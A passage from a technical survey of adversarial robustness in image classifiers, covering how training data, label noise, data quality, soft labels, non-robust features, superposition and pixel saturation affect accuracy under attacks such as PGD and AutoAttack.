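|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | none | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Large | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

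Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the data, because they use the same network and the same amount of training. Ten times as many images add 1.4 points under attack, but the larger set also covers about 19,000 classes instead of 1,000. From the third row on, training also lasts longer, and in the last row the network is larger as well. Using a larger network seems to help much only with the extra images. Moving from the large network to the huge one added 0.2 points on ImageNet alone but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K.

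A still larger network with a billion parameters, trained on DataComp-1B, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, up from the previous best of 59.6%. Standard accuracy rose by less, from 78.9% to 83.9%, so the attack success rate fell from about 24% to 15%. The improvement is mostly in resistance to attack, unlike much of the gain in the CIFAR-10 mixing experiment.

*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, using generated images in training. If the perturbation budget is also the usual 4/255, this is the highest published figure, by only half a point. They found that the training loss could start to oscillate, after which the network overfitted to the attacks, and they had to change the training to limit this. Researchers have also begun to use the AdvXL networks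 as components of larger models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares them with other robust image networks inside language models that accept images.

Records on a fixed test set may also overstate progress if generated training images resemble the test images too closely. *Rethinking RobustBench*, by Pan, Tang and colleagues, investigates whether this resemblance inflates robustness scores on the benchmark. Some resemblance is unavoidable, since a good CIFAR-10 generator should produce pictures like those in CIFAR-10. It becomes a problem if people read the score as robustness on photographs in general. A network's training images could cover CIFAR-10 well and other photographs poorly, and the CIFAR-10 test set would not reveal this.

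### Attacked images that also fool people

The best networks still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images after an adversarial attack. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether all of these attacks are fair, in the sense that people can still classify the altered images correctly. Their network classified 73.71% of 10,000 attacked images correctly. Three people classified the 2,629 altered images it got wrong and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. The researchers also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can process images, classify the altered images.

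An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network, for example seeing a dog where the original showed a horse. The rest were too unclear to recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy would be 79.49%.

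On average, the people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly. If they had also classified correctly every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the formula predicts. The match is suggestive but may be a coincidence. If people misread even 2% of the other 7,371 images, their accuracy would be about 89%. The sample was also very small and unusual, since all three people were members of the research team. The attack was designed to fool the network, not people, so the 90% figure does not measure human robustness.

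The number of invalid images also depends on the network. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that altered images fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. An attacker can defeat an ordinary network with faint patterns, but has to alter shapes that people also rely on to defeat a robust one.

If more people make the same judgements, the results weaken Yang and colleagues' argument that a classifier could be both accurate and perfectly robust on CIFAR-10 at this perturbation size. They based this argument on the large distances between images of different classes. But an altered image of a horse can be far from every photograph of a dog in the dataset and still look like a dog. A classifier that kept the label "horse" would be correct on the benchmark but disagree with people who see the image.

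Attacks used during training can also change what an image appears to show. Bartoldson and colleagues give the example of a horse image that the ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training keeps the original label on such images, so it may itself introduce some wrong labels. The researchers present this as a preliminary observation and do not say how often it occurs.

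## Experiments that change the labels

An experiment can change only the labels and leave the training images as they are. Paleka and Sanyal's theorem predicts that fitting wrong labels makes a classifier vulnerable, but only when the training set is impossibly large. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues had already tested this on real networks in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) and found the vulnerability with ordinary datasets.

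### Wrong labels added on purpose

Their simplest experiment used only two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made each of the 4,000 training examples by copying one of the two images and adding random noise to its pixels, then flipped a chosen fraction of the labels. They trained a small network on these examples and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at an L-infinity budget of 64/255.

When the pixel noise was weak, the copies of each digit were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, so its error stayed low with or without an attack. Stronger pixel noise made each copy distinctive enough for the network to memorise its label. With a pixel-noise variance of 1, the network still classified nearly all unaltered test images correctly over a range of label-noise rates, but its error under attack rose considerably.

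Sanyal and colleagues randomly labeled part of the full MNIST training set. As that part grew, a convolutional network's error under attack rose sharply, while its error on unattacked images grew much more slowly. The images, the network and the attack procedure stayed the same, so the labels must have caused the changes in error.

Paleka and Sanyal compared their theorem with CIFAR-10 measurements from the same line of research. When 70% of the labels were wrong, the error under attack was 80%, but this probably includes some images that the classifier would get wrong even without an attack.

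The proposed mechanism is that each memorised error leaves a region of wrong answers near correct inputs. To look for these regions, Sanyal and colleagues plotted the two-digit network's internal representation of each example during training. After 20 iterations, the network classified the correctly labelled examples well but had not yet fitted the wrong labels, and the attack found few adversarial examples. By iteration 160, it had fitted all the labels, and most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled ones. For example, altered 0s that the network classified as 1s lay near 0s mislabelled as 1s. Stopping training early would have prevented many of these adversarial examples.

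"Close" here means close inside the network, and the distances between the images themselves are much larger. Two photographs within 0.004 of each other, the larger budget in the CIFAR-10 measurements, would be practically identical, differing by at most one step on the 0–255 scale in every colour value. There can't be enough such pairs to produce 80% error. The attacker therefore does not reach the mislabelled photograph, and the region of wrong answers around it must extend close to many correctly labelled photographs. This fits Paleka and Sanyal's conjecture about how networks fit wrong labels, and it would explain why the damage appears with only 50,000 images.

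### Errors made by people

MNIST and CIFAR-10 already contain some wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues found examples in both by looking through the training images where robust networks' predictions differed from the given labels. Ordinary networks had learned these wrong labels.

Random label flips are a poor imitation of human labelling errors. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which three people labelled each image and the majority vote set its label. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. They trained one network on the human labels until it fitted them all, another on labels with the same rate of uniformly random errors, and a third on the original labels, then attacked all three with PGD. On both datasets, the human errors reduced robustness less than the random ones. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human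 errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

The explanation that people mostly mislabel unusual images was tested with a memorisation score, which measures how much a network's loss on an image rises when the image is left out of training. A high score means that the network can learn little about that image from the rest of the dataset. The images that people had mislabelled scored above their class average.

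People also tend to confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, while a random flip may label a frog as a truck. This similarity could reduce the harm too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Putting random wrong labels on exactly the images that people mislabelled would separate them.

### Adversarial training on wrong labels

Adversarial training partly prevents a network from fitting wrong labels. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, an ordinary network fitted every training label. An adversarially trained network's predictions differed from the training labels on 997 images, 994 of which had random labels. But about 8,100 of the 9,000 random labels would have been wrong, so the network still fitted roughly seven in eight of the wrong labels.

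Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, found a stronger effect when they flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. After 100 epochs, ordinary networks fitted the wrong labels as well as the correct ones, whereas adversarially trained networks fitted far fewer of the wrong ones. On MNIST, adversarial training alone brought standard accuracy close to the level reached with clean labels. On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels still reduced accuracy somewhat.

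They attribute this to smoothing. Adversarial training requires the network to keep its prediction constant in a small region around each training image. Correctly labelled images usually outnumber the mislabelled ones nearby, which makes it hard for the network to form a small island of the wrong class among them. Any island that does form is easy to attack, so suspect labels can be found by counting the PGD steps needed to change the network's prediction. If a single step is enough, the label is probably wrong.

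The same count also picks out rare images with correct labels, and a robust network can fail to learn these too. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical images, one in the training set and one in the test set, that an ordinary network classified correctly and an adversarially trained one got wrong. In each pair, the training image looked unlike the rest of its class. They suggest that failing to learn such images is part of why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy on unaltered training images fell from 99.98% with ordinary training to 86.03% with adversarial training at an L2 budget of 1, and standard accuracy fell from 95.25% to 81.62%.

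### Removing the images that are hardest to learn

Images that a robust network can't learn may be useless or even harmful to it. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, identified such images by their learning stability, the share of training epochs in which the network classifies an image correctly under attack. They ranked the images by stability, averaged the rankings from ten training runs, and called the lowest-ranked images low-quality. Many of these look ambiguous or fit their labels badly, but after inspecting them Dong and colleagues concluded that low quality is not simply label noise.

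They then removed a growing share of the training images, either at random or starting with the lowest quality, and trained a new network each time. Random removal quickly lowered accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. By starting with the lowest-quality images, they could remove up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

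Removing low-quality images also reduced robust overfitting, the decline in accuracy on attacked test images that often begins partway through adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, removing roughly the lowest-quality 30% of images eliminated this decline, but removing images at random did not.

The table shows the effect of removing the lowest-quality 20% of CIFAR-10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's predictions on an image and on its attacked version. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

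| Training method | Training budget | Images removed | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | none | 83.9% | 48.1% | 43% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 20% | 82.3% | 48.2% | 41% |
| PGD | 12/255 | none | 76.1% | 49.0% | 36% |
| PGD | 12/255 | 20% | 77.9% | 49.2% | 37% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | none | 81.7% | 48.2% | 41% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 20% | 78.2% | 49.4% | 37% |
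| TRADES | 12/255 | none | 76.6% | 45.4% | 41% |
| TRADES | 12/255 | 20% | 73.5% | 46.9% | 36% |

Accuracy under attack rises by at most about 1.5 points, and standard accuracy falls in three of the four cases. Ordinary training benefits from these same images. When Dong and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into low-quality and high-quality halves, ordinary training reached higher standard accuracy on the low-quality half, while adversarial training did much better on the high-quality half.

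The gain from removing the images also shrank as networks grew, and removal harmed a considerably larger network. Whether an image is low quality therefore depends partly on what a given network can learn. Dong and colleagues don't recommend removal as a defence.

Low-quality training images can also make a weak attack overstate robustness by more. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy was 52.1% under a ten-step PGD attack, four points higher than under the stronger AutoAttack. Removing more of the low-quality images narrowed this gap. GAIRAT, a training method that gives extra weight to images that an attack can make the model misclassify in few steps, reached 59.5% under PGD but only 32.3% under AutoAttack.

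### Labels that the attack makes wrong

Ambiguous images may be especially troublesome in adversarial training, because a small change can push them into another class while the label stays the same. Dong, Liu and Shang examined this in a second paper, *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021). They treat an image's true label as a set of probabilities, which can be pictured as the share of people who would choose each class. If everyone calls a picture a cat before the attack and 90% do so afterwards, the label "cat" is 10% wrong. When the attack does this to every picture, the effect is comparable to mislabelling 10% of the training set, although no single picture looks badly mislabelled.

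They prove a lower bound on this noise, which has roughly the form

share of wrong labels ≥ c × ε × (1 − q) − corrections

Here q is the average probability of the given label on unaltered images, and c depends on how steeply the probabilities change from one image to the next. The corrections account for curvature and the limited size of the training set. The label of a perfectly clear image has a probability of 1, which is the maximum, so a small change to the image hardly lowers it. A small change lowers the probability more when the image is ambiguous, because the probability is already sloping there. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the main term ten times smaller.

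The bound assumes an attacker who lowers the true probability. A real attacker lowers a network's estimate of that probability. With an ordinary network, this may not change what people see. Dong and colleagues argue that an adversarially trained network's estimates come close to the true probabilities, so the problem should grow as the network becomes more robust. The invalid test images that Bartoldson and colleagues found with their best network are consistent with this argument.

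To test the idea, Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network normally on the altered images. The new network overfitted badly when the attack budget was 16/255. Training on the original images, or on images with random noise at a budget of 80/255, caused no overfitting. These results are what one would expect if the attack had made the labels less accurate, but they are not conclusive. Unlike random noise, an attack also adds non-robust features of other classes, which could cause overfitting even where people would still agree with the label.

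Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) report a result in *NoiLIn* that seems to contradict the label-noise explanation. They deliberately flipped labels during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, choosing different images each time, and this reduced robust overfitting. At rates up to 30%, flipping more labels gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training. Too many flips early on could make training collapse, so their final method raises the rate gradually.

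A network can memorise a wrong label that stays the same, but not one that keeps changing. Suppose each label has a 30% chance of being flipped to one of nine other classes each time the network trains on the image. Over many epochs, the average label is 70% the correct class and about 3.3% each of the others. The usual loss is a sum over the classes weighted by the label, so its average is the same as if the network had trained on that mixed label throughout. The flips therefore indirectly train the network to be less certain.

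The effect depended on which step used the wrong labels. When Zhang and colleagues used flipped labels only to compute the attack and trained on the correct ones, standard accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. The attack was computed to move the image away from a class it didn't belong to, so it often moved the image further into its own class.

### Softer labels

An experimenter can also write the uncertainty directly into the labels. The simplest way is label smoothing, which takes a little weight from the given class of every image and spreads it over the other classes. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a small gain from smoothing on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack with ten restarts was 52.3% without smoothing and at most 53.0% with it. With a different attack loss, the gain was under 0.4 points. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against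 Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that smoothing reduced robustness when applied to extra photographs that a network had labelled. Smoothing changes the labels of clear and ambiguous images in the same way, so it adds no information about which labels are doubtful.

For photographs nobody knows the true probabilities, but for some radio signals they can be calculated. A transmitter encodes data with one of several modulation schemes, each of which has a fixed set of points that it can send. The receiver has to work out which scheme it is hearing. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification*, simulated the signals and so knew the noise level σ. The likelihood of a scheme is then proportional to

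product over all received points of [ average over the scheme's points of e^(−distance² / 2σ²) ]

One scheme has points at +1 and −1, and another adds two points at right angles to these, also at distance 1 from the centre. A single point received at 0.9 favours the two-point scheme by 65% to 35% if σ is 0.5, but the odds are almost even if σ is 2. The original label assigns 100% probability to one scheme in both cases.

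Maroto and colleagues trained networks to distinguish 20 schemes, using three versions of the training data: one with the original labels, one without the signals whose label was not the most likely scheme, and one with the calculated probabilities as labels. The calculation doesn't apply to six of the schemes, so those kept their original labels. The table gives the results with plain random noise, under a seven-step PGD attack with 1% of the signal's power.

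| Training | Labels | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 85.9% | 19.5% |
| Ordinary | Wrong ones removed | 86.3% | 24.6% |
| Ordinary | Calculated probabilities | 86.6% | 27.3% |
| Adversarial | Original | 57.4% | 54.7% |
| Adversarial | Wrong ones removed | 64.5% | 58.4% |
| Adversarial | Calculated probabilities | 67.0% | 59.4% |

With ordinary training, better labels hardly affected standard accuracy but raised accuracy under attack by almost eight points. The benefit nearly disappeared when the simulated signals were distorted on their way to the receiver, as happens with reflections. Accuracy under attack then rose only from 18.9% to 20.0% with ordinary training and didn't rise at all with adversarial training. The calculation used to produce the labels ignores this distortion, so its probabilities were a worse guide to what the network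 received. The attack used seven steps, which is weak by current standards, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

For images, a trained "teacher" network can supply the probabilities instead, and a "student" network learns from them. This method is called distillation. In the doctoral thesis *The influence of data on adversarial robustness*, Maroto Morales (2024) used it to improve leading robust image classifiers. The improvement depended on the amount and quality of the data and was concentrated on the inputs that were hardest for the network.

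The thesis also describes a different method, which adjusts the size of the training attack for images that the attack may push into another class, and removes the images furthest from any class boundary. This is nearly the opposite of removing the hardest images, and it raised standard accuracy significantly while robustness stayed similar. Hard images may therefore be worth keeping if the attack leaves their labels valid.

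### Finer labels, and the limits of correct ones

Correct labels specify the class of each training example but not how far the decision boundary should be from it, so a network trained on them can still be vulnerable. Sanyal and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on correctly labelled artificial data in which two classes formed many separate clusters. The networks drew simple boundaries that passed close to some clusters, while a nearest-neighbour classifier drew a more complicated boundary with wider margins.

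More detailed labels can lead a network to learn a better boundary, because giving each cluster its own label forces the network to separate clusters it could otherwise have lumped together. Sanyal and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. Without adversarial training, they trained one network on the groups and another on the 100 classes, then added up the second network's scores within each group. The network trained on finer labels made fewer errors under attack at every attack budget they tested. Those errors include mistakes on unaltered images, so better standard accuracy may account for part of the gain.

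Correcting the labels of a dataset like CIFAR-10 would probably do little for robustness, since the human labeling errors in Paleka and Sanyal's experiment did almost no harm. Label cleaning should matter more where errors are frequent and spread evenly over typical inputs. But even in the radio experiment, where many labels were doubtful, removing the wrong ones added only about 5 points to an ordinary network's accuracy under attack. Adversarial training on the original labels added 35 points, although it lowered standard accuracy by 28 points.

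## Experiments that change the features

To test feature richness, experimenters have to change what the images contain, not just improve their labels. Ilyas and colleagues propose that ordinary training produces vulnerable classifiers because photographs contain non-robust features. If so, ordinary training on images without those features should produce a more robust classifier.

### Images without non-robust features

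Nobody can list the non-robust features of a photograph and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. The layer just before the class scores turns each image into a row of numbers, and the network's decision depends only on these numbers. The procedure for CIFAR-10 was:

1. Train a network adversarially at an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image, say of a cat, and record its row of numbers.
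3. Pick another training image at random, say of a truck, and change its pixels in 1,000 steps until its numbers are close to the cat's.
4. Store the result with the label "cat".

The new picture has the cat features that the robust network uses. Features that the network doesn't use should stay roughly as they were in the truck picture. Because the truck was chosen at random, these remaining features don't predict the label, so learning them doesn't help a new network.

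As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure using an ordinarily trained network, which keeps non-robust features, as the filter. They then trained new networks on each set and tested them on the original test images.

| Training method | Training images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
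| Ordinary | Filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Filtered by a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial | Original | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Networks trained on the two filtered sets had similar standard accuracy, but their accuracy under attack differed by 47 percentage points at the smaller budget. Running PGD for up to 2,500 steps barely changed the result. Networks with other architectures behaved the same way, so the filtered images did not simply encode the first network's parameters.

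The robustness still came indirectly from adversarial training, because the filter was an adversarially trained network. The experiment shows that a training set can transfer robustness to a new network, but nobody could collect such a set by taking photographs. The new network also lacked much of the filter's robustness. Under attack at the smaller budget, it correctly classified 77% of its own training images, 62% of new filtered images, and 48% of ordinary test images.

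### Images with only non-robust features

In a second experiment, which reversed the first, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image within an L2 budget of 0.5 until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. The whole training set therefore looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

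In one version, the researchers chose the wrong class at random, so the visible content of a picture was almost unrelated to its label. In the other, they always used the next class on the list, so they labeled every dog "frog" and every cat "deer". A network that learned from visible shapes would then classify dogs as frogs and get nearly every test image wrong.

The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly in the random version of the experiment and 43.7% in the fixed version, compared with 10% for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class of ordinary photographs.

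Such patterns would also explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. When the researchers trained five architectures on the fixed-label set, attacks designed for the original network more often fooled those with higher test accuracy.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the random version. An attack that pushes a dog towards "frog" can also make its robust features slightly more frog-like, and a network can learn from that change. A linear classifier restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random version, but only 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the fixed version. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%.) The fixed version is therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

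### Attacks that use no shared features

An attack that follows the gradient towards "plane" may make the sky a little bluer, and blue really is a clue to planes. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for attacks that avoid such clues. He trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for changes that minimised

loss of the attacked network on the wrong class + average loss of the ten others on the correct class

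The resulting images fool the attacked network, but the other ten networks still classify them correctly. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with these images. The table gives his results at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The last two columns are for a new network trained on the altered and relabelled images.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a newly trained network | Test images given the correct label | Test images given the next class's label |
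|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

His attack worked almost as often as PGD but hardly ever transferred to other networks, and the new network learned only from the visible content. An attacker can therefore fool an ordinary network on nearly every image without using features that other networks share.

Even in the PGD row, more test images received the next class's label than the correct one, so visible features had the stronger influence. With L2 attacks at a budget of 2.5, more images received the correct label (33.2%) than the next class's label (27.3%). How much a network relies on non-robust features rather than visible ones seems to depend on the attack that produced its training images.

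Nakkiran also built a dataset with no vulnerable features. Its images are entirely black or white, with slight pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a classifier that uses overall brightness can withstand an L-infinity change of 0.9. A network that had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

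In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that adversarial examples can also come from bugs, and say they never meant to blame the dataset alone. They claim that fixing the bugs would not prevent attacks on useful features. They add that Nakkiran's attacks do not transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, as their explanation of transfer predicts. This seems right, but likewise, removing every non-robust feature from the data would not make a network safe if it fits the remaining data badly.

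### Training without labels

All of these networks learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features also help networks learn without labels. They made filtered versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and trained networks on them, using labels and using three methods that don't need them. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match two altered copies of the same image; in masked modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches; and in diffusion, it learns to remove noise. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images.

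On Tiny-ImageNet, images with non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.65 when the network learned from labels, but less than 0.15 with contrastive learning or diffusion. Images with robust features gave at least 0.77 with all three methods. Attacks likewise transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

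Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning and not real features of images. This dispute is partly about what counts as a "real" feature. A classifier that learns from labels is vulnerable through these features whether or not other methods use them, and a method trained without labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting them. The result does suggest that one kind of training can produce a more vulnerable model than another from the same photographs.

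Li and colleagues also tested the robust images with AutoAttack. At an L2 budget of 0.5, ordinary training on images from an L2-robust filter gave 18.9% accuracy, not far below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD. Ordinary training on filtered images gave 12.4% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, which is a harder test because it allows changes with an L2 length of up to 0.87. After contrastive learning on filtered images, accuracy was as low as 0.2%. The protection from robust features in the training set was thus limited and depended on the training method.

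### Many features in few neurons

A newer explanation places the vulnerability in how a network stores features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. It assigns each feature a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across the neurons. With more directions than neurons, they can't all be at right angles, so features interfere with one another. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

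aⱼ + sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where vᵢ · vⱼ measures the overlap between two directions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes why this rarely matters on natural images: only a few features are active at a time. An attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally.

Suppose every overlap has a size of 0.05. A natural image with five other features at full strength, and overlaps of random sign, disturbs the reading by about 0.05 × √5 ≈ 0.11. An attacker who activates 200 features at a tenth of full strength, each with the sign that pushes the reading the same way, shifts it by

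200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1

which looks like a fully active feature. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear classifier, with features in place of pixels. Superposition is also common. ResNet-18, a standard image network, derives its 1,000 ImageNet class scores from only 512 numbers.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) conclude from their experiments that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Superposition would explain why these examples look like noise, because the attack changes many features whose only connection is that they interfere with the target. They also find that adversarial training reduces superposition.

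*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which would leave the network with fewer features to store and let it keep them further apart. In experiments that varied how rarely features occur, adversarially trained models consistently dropped more features than ordinary models did. The dropped features had interfered more, on average, than those that remained. Many of the remaining features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, which minimizes interference with other features.

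If this explanation is right, richer data could make a network of fixed size less robust even when the extra features are robust ones, because the network has to pack them more tightly. A larger network should then recover some of the lost robustness. Varying the number of features and the number of neurons separately would test this.

### Strong and faint components of CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert removed parts of the images directly, without using a network as a filter. They divided CIFAR-10 into principal components, which are easiest to picture for images with only two pixels. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so plotting one against the other gives a long, narrow cloud along the diagonal. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, here the overall brightness. The second is at right angles to it and measures the difference between the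 pixels. The variance along a component is the average squared distance from the mean in that direction, and measures how much the images differ along it.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,072 principal components, ordered by decreasing variance. Prach and Lampert deleted some of these components, turned the rest back into images, and trained two networks on these images, an ordinary one and one with restricted layers that make certification easy. The certified figures are for an L2 budget of 36/255.

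| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, restricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

Components 513 to 3,072 hold only 2% of the variance but are enough for 85% standard accuracy. Adding them to the 16 strongest components doubles standard accuracy, from 43% to 86%, but raises certified robust accuracy by only four points. The intermediate components, 17 to 512, matter far more for robustness. Without them, certified robust accuracy falls from 62% to 35%, while standard accuracy falls by only eight points.

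A classifier that uses only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, still reaches 39% standard accuracy. A rough calculation shows why a robust classifier can't use them. The colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an image typically lies at an L2 distance of √3,072 × 0.25 ≈ 14 from the average image. The last 1,024 components contribute about √0.0002 × 14 ≈ 0.2 to this distance. Two images therefore differ in these components by about √2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.28, and the budget of 0.14 is enough to move one of them halfway to the other.

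CIFAR-10 thus partly resembles the data in the "No Free Robustness" theorem, which contain a faint clue to the label. But the 16 strongest components of CIFAR-10 allow some robust classification of new images, whereas the strong features in the theorem allowed almost none. The certified figures also come from a different kind of network than the standard accuracies, so the experiment does not show how much more robust an ordinary network would become if the faint components were removed.

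### The same pictures with different pixel values

Robustness depends on the perturbation budget, so changing the size of a feature should change robustness even if the feature's meaning stays the same. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) begins with a case where this effect is easy to calculate. Each input has d values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In one task the label depends on whether the first value exceeds 1/2, and in the other it depends on whether the sum of all the values exceeds d/2. An invertible transformation turns one task into the other, and a perfect classifier exists for each.

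With d = 3,072 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, an attacker can defeat the perfect classifier for the first task only when the first value is within 0.031 of 1/2, which happens for about 6% of inputs. In the second task, the total has a standard deviation of 16 and the attacker can shift it by about 96, so almost every input is vulnerable.

For real images, Ding and colleagues used saturation, which pushes each pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

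new value = 1/2 + sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2

At p = 2 the values don't change. At p = 8 a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at infinite p every value becomes 0 or 1. The researchers trained and tested new networks at each level of p, and attacked the adversarially trained ones with ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Saturation level p | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
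|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (softer than the original) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Unlimited | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

The standard accuracy of ordinary networks fell by two points between the original images and level 16, while accuracy under attack rose by 36 points. Smoothing MNIST digits lowered accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.3 from 95.1% to 83.1% at the strongest level, while the standard accuracy of ordinary networks stayed at about 99%. Brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 images also changed robust accuracy considerably, so two cameras with different exposure settings could produce datasets that differ in robustness.

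Ten steps of PGD are a weak test by current standards, but on MNIST there is also evidence from proofs of robustness. Ding and colleagues' training method reached 97.0% certified robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 on digits rounded to pure black and white, compared with 62.3% on the original digits. The true difference may be smaller, since the provably robust network that Croce and Hein tested does much better on the original digits.

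Robustness can improve even when the images lose information. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to outlines, the standard accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

It is less clear why saturation helps. Letting the attack push pixels beyond their normal range hardly changed the results, so the benefit doesn't seem to come mainly from the attacker being unable to brighten a pixel that is already at 1. Saturation also moves the classes further apart, but that isn't the whole explanation. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of ordinary and black-and-white digits until the distances between classes matched those of smoothed digits. At one such distance, the networks kept their original prediction under attack on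 91.3% of the smoothed digits, 94.6% of the ordinary ones and 98.6% of the black-and-white ones.

Part of the reason may be that saturation enlarges small differences near mid-grey. At level 8, values of 0.49 and 0.51 become 0.31 and 0.69. The gap between them grows from less than the attack budget of 8/255 to about twelve times that budget, so a faint feature can become a robust one. But this protects a classifier only if the attacker is limited to perturbing the saturated image. An attacker who can alter the original photograph can still change 0.49 to 0.51 before saturation.

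### Adding another sensor

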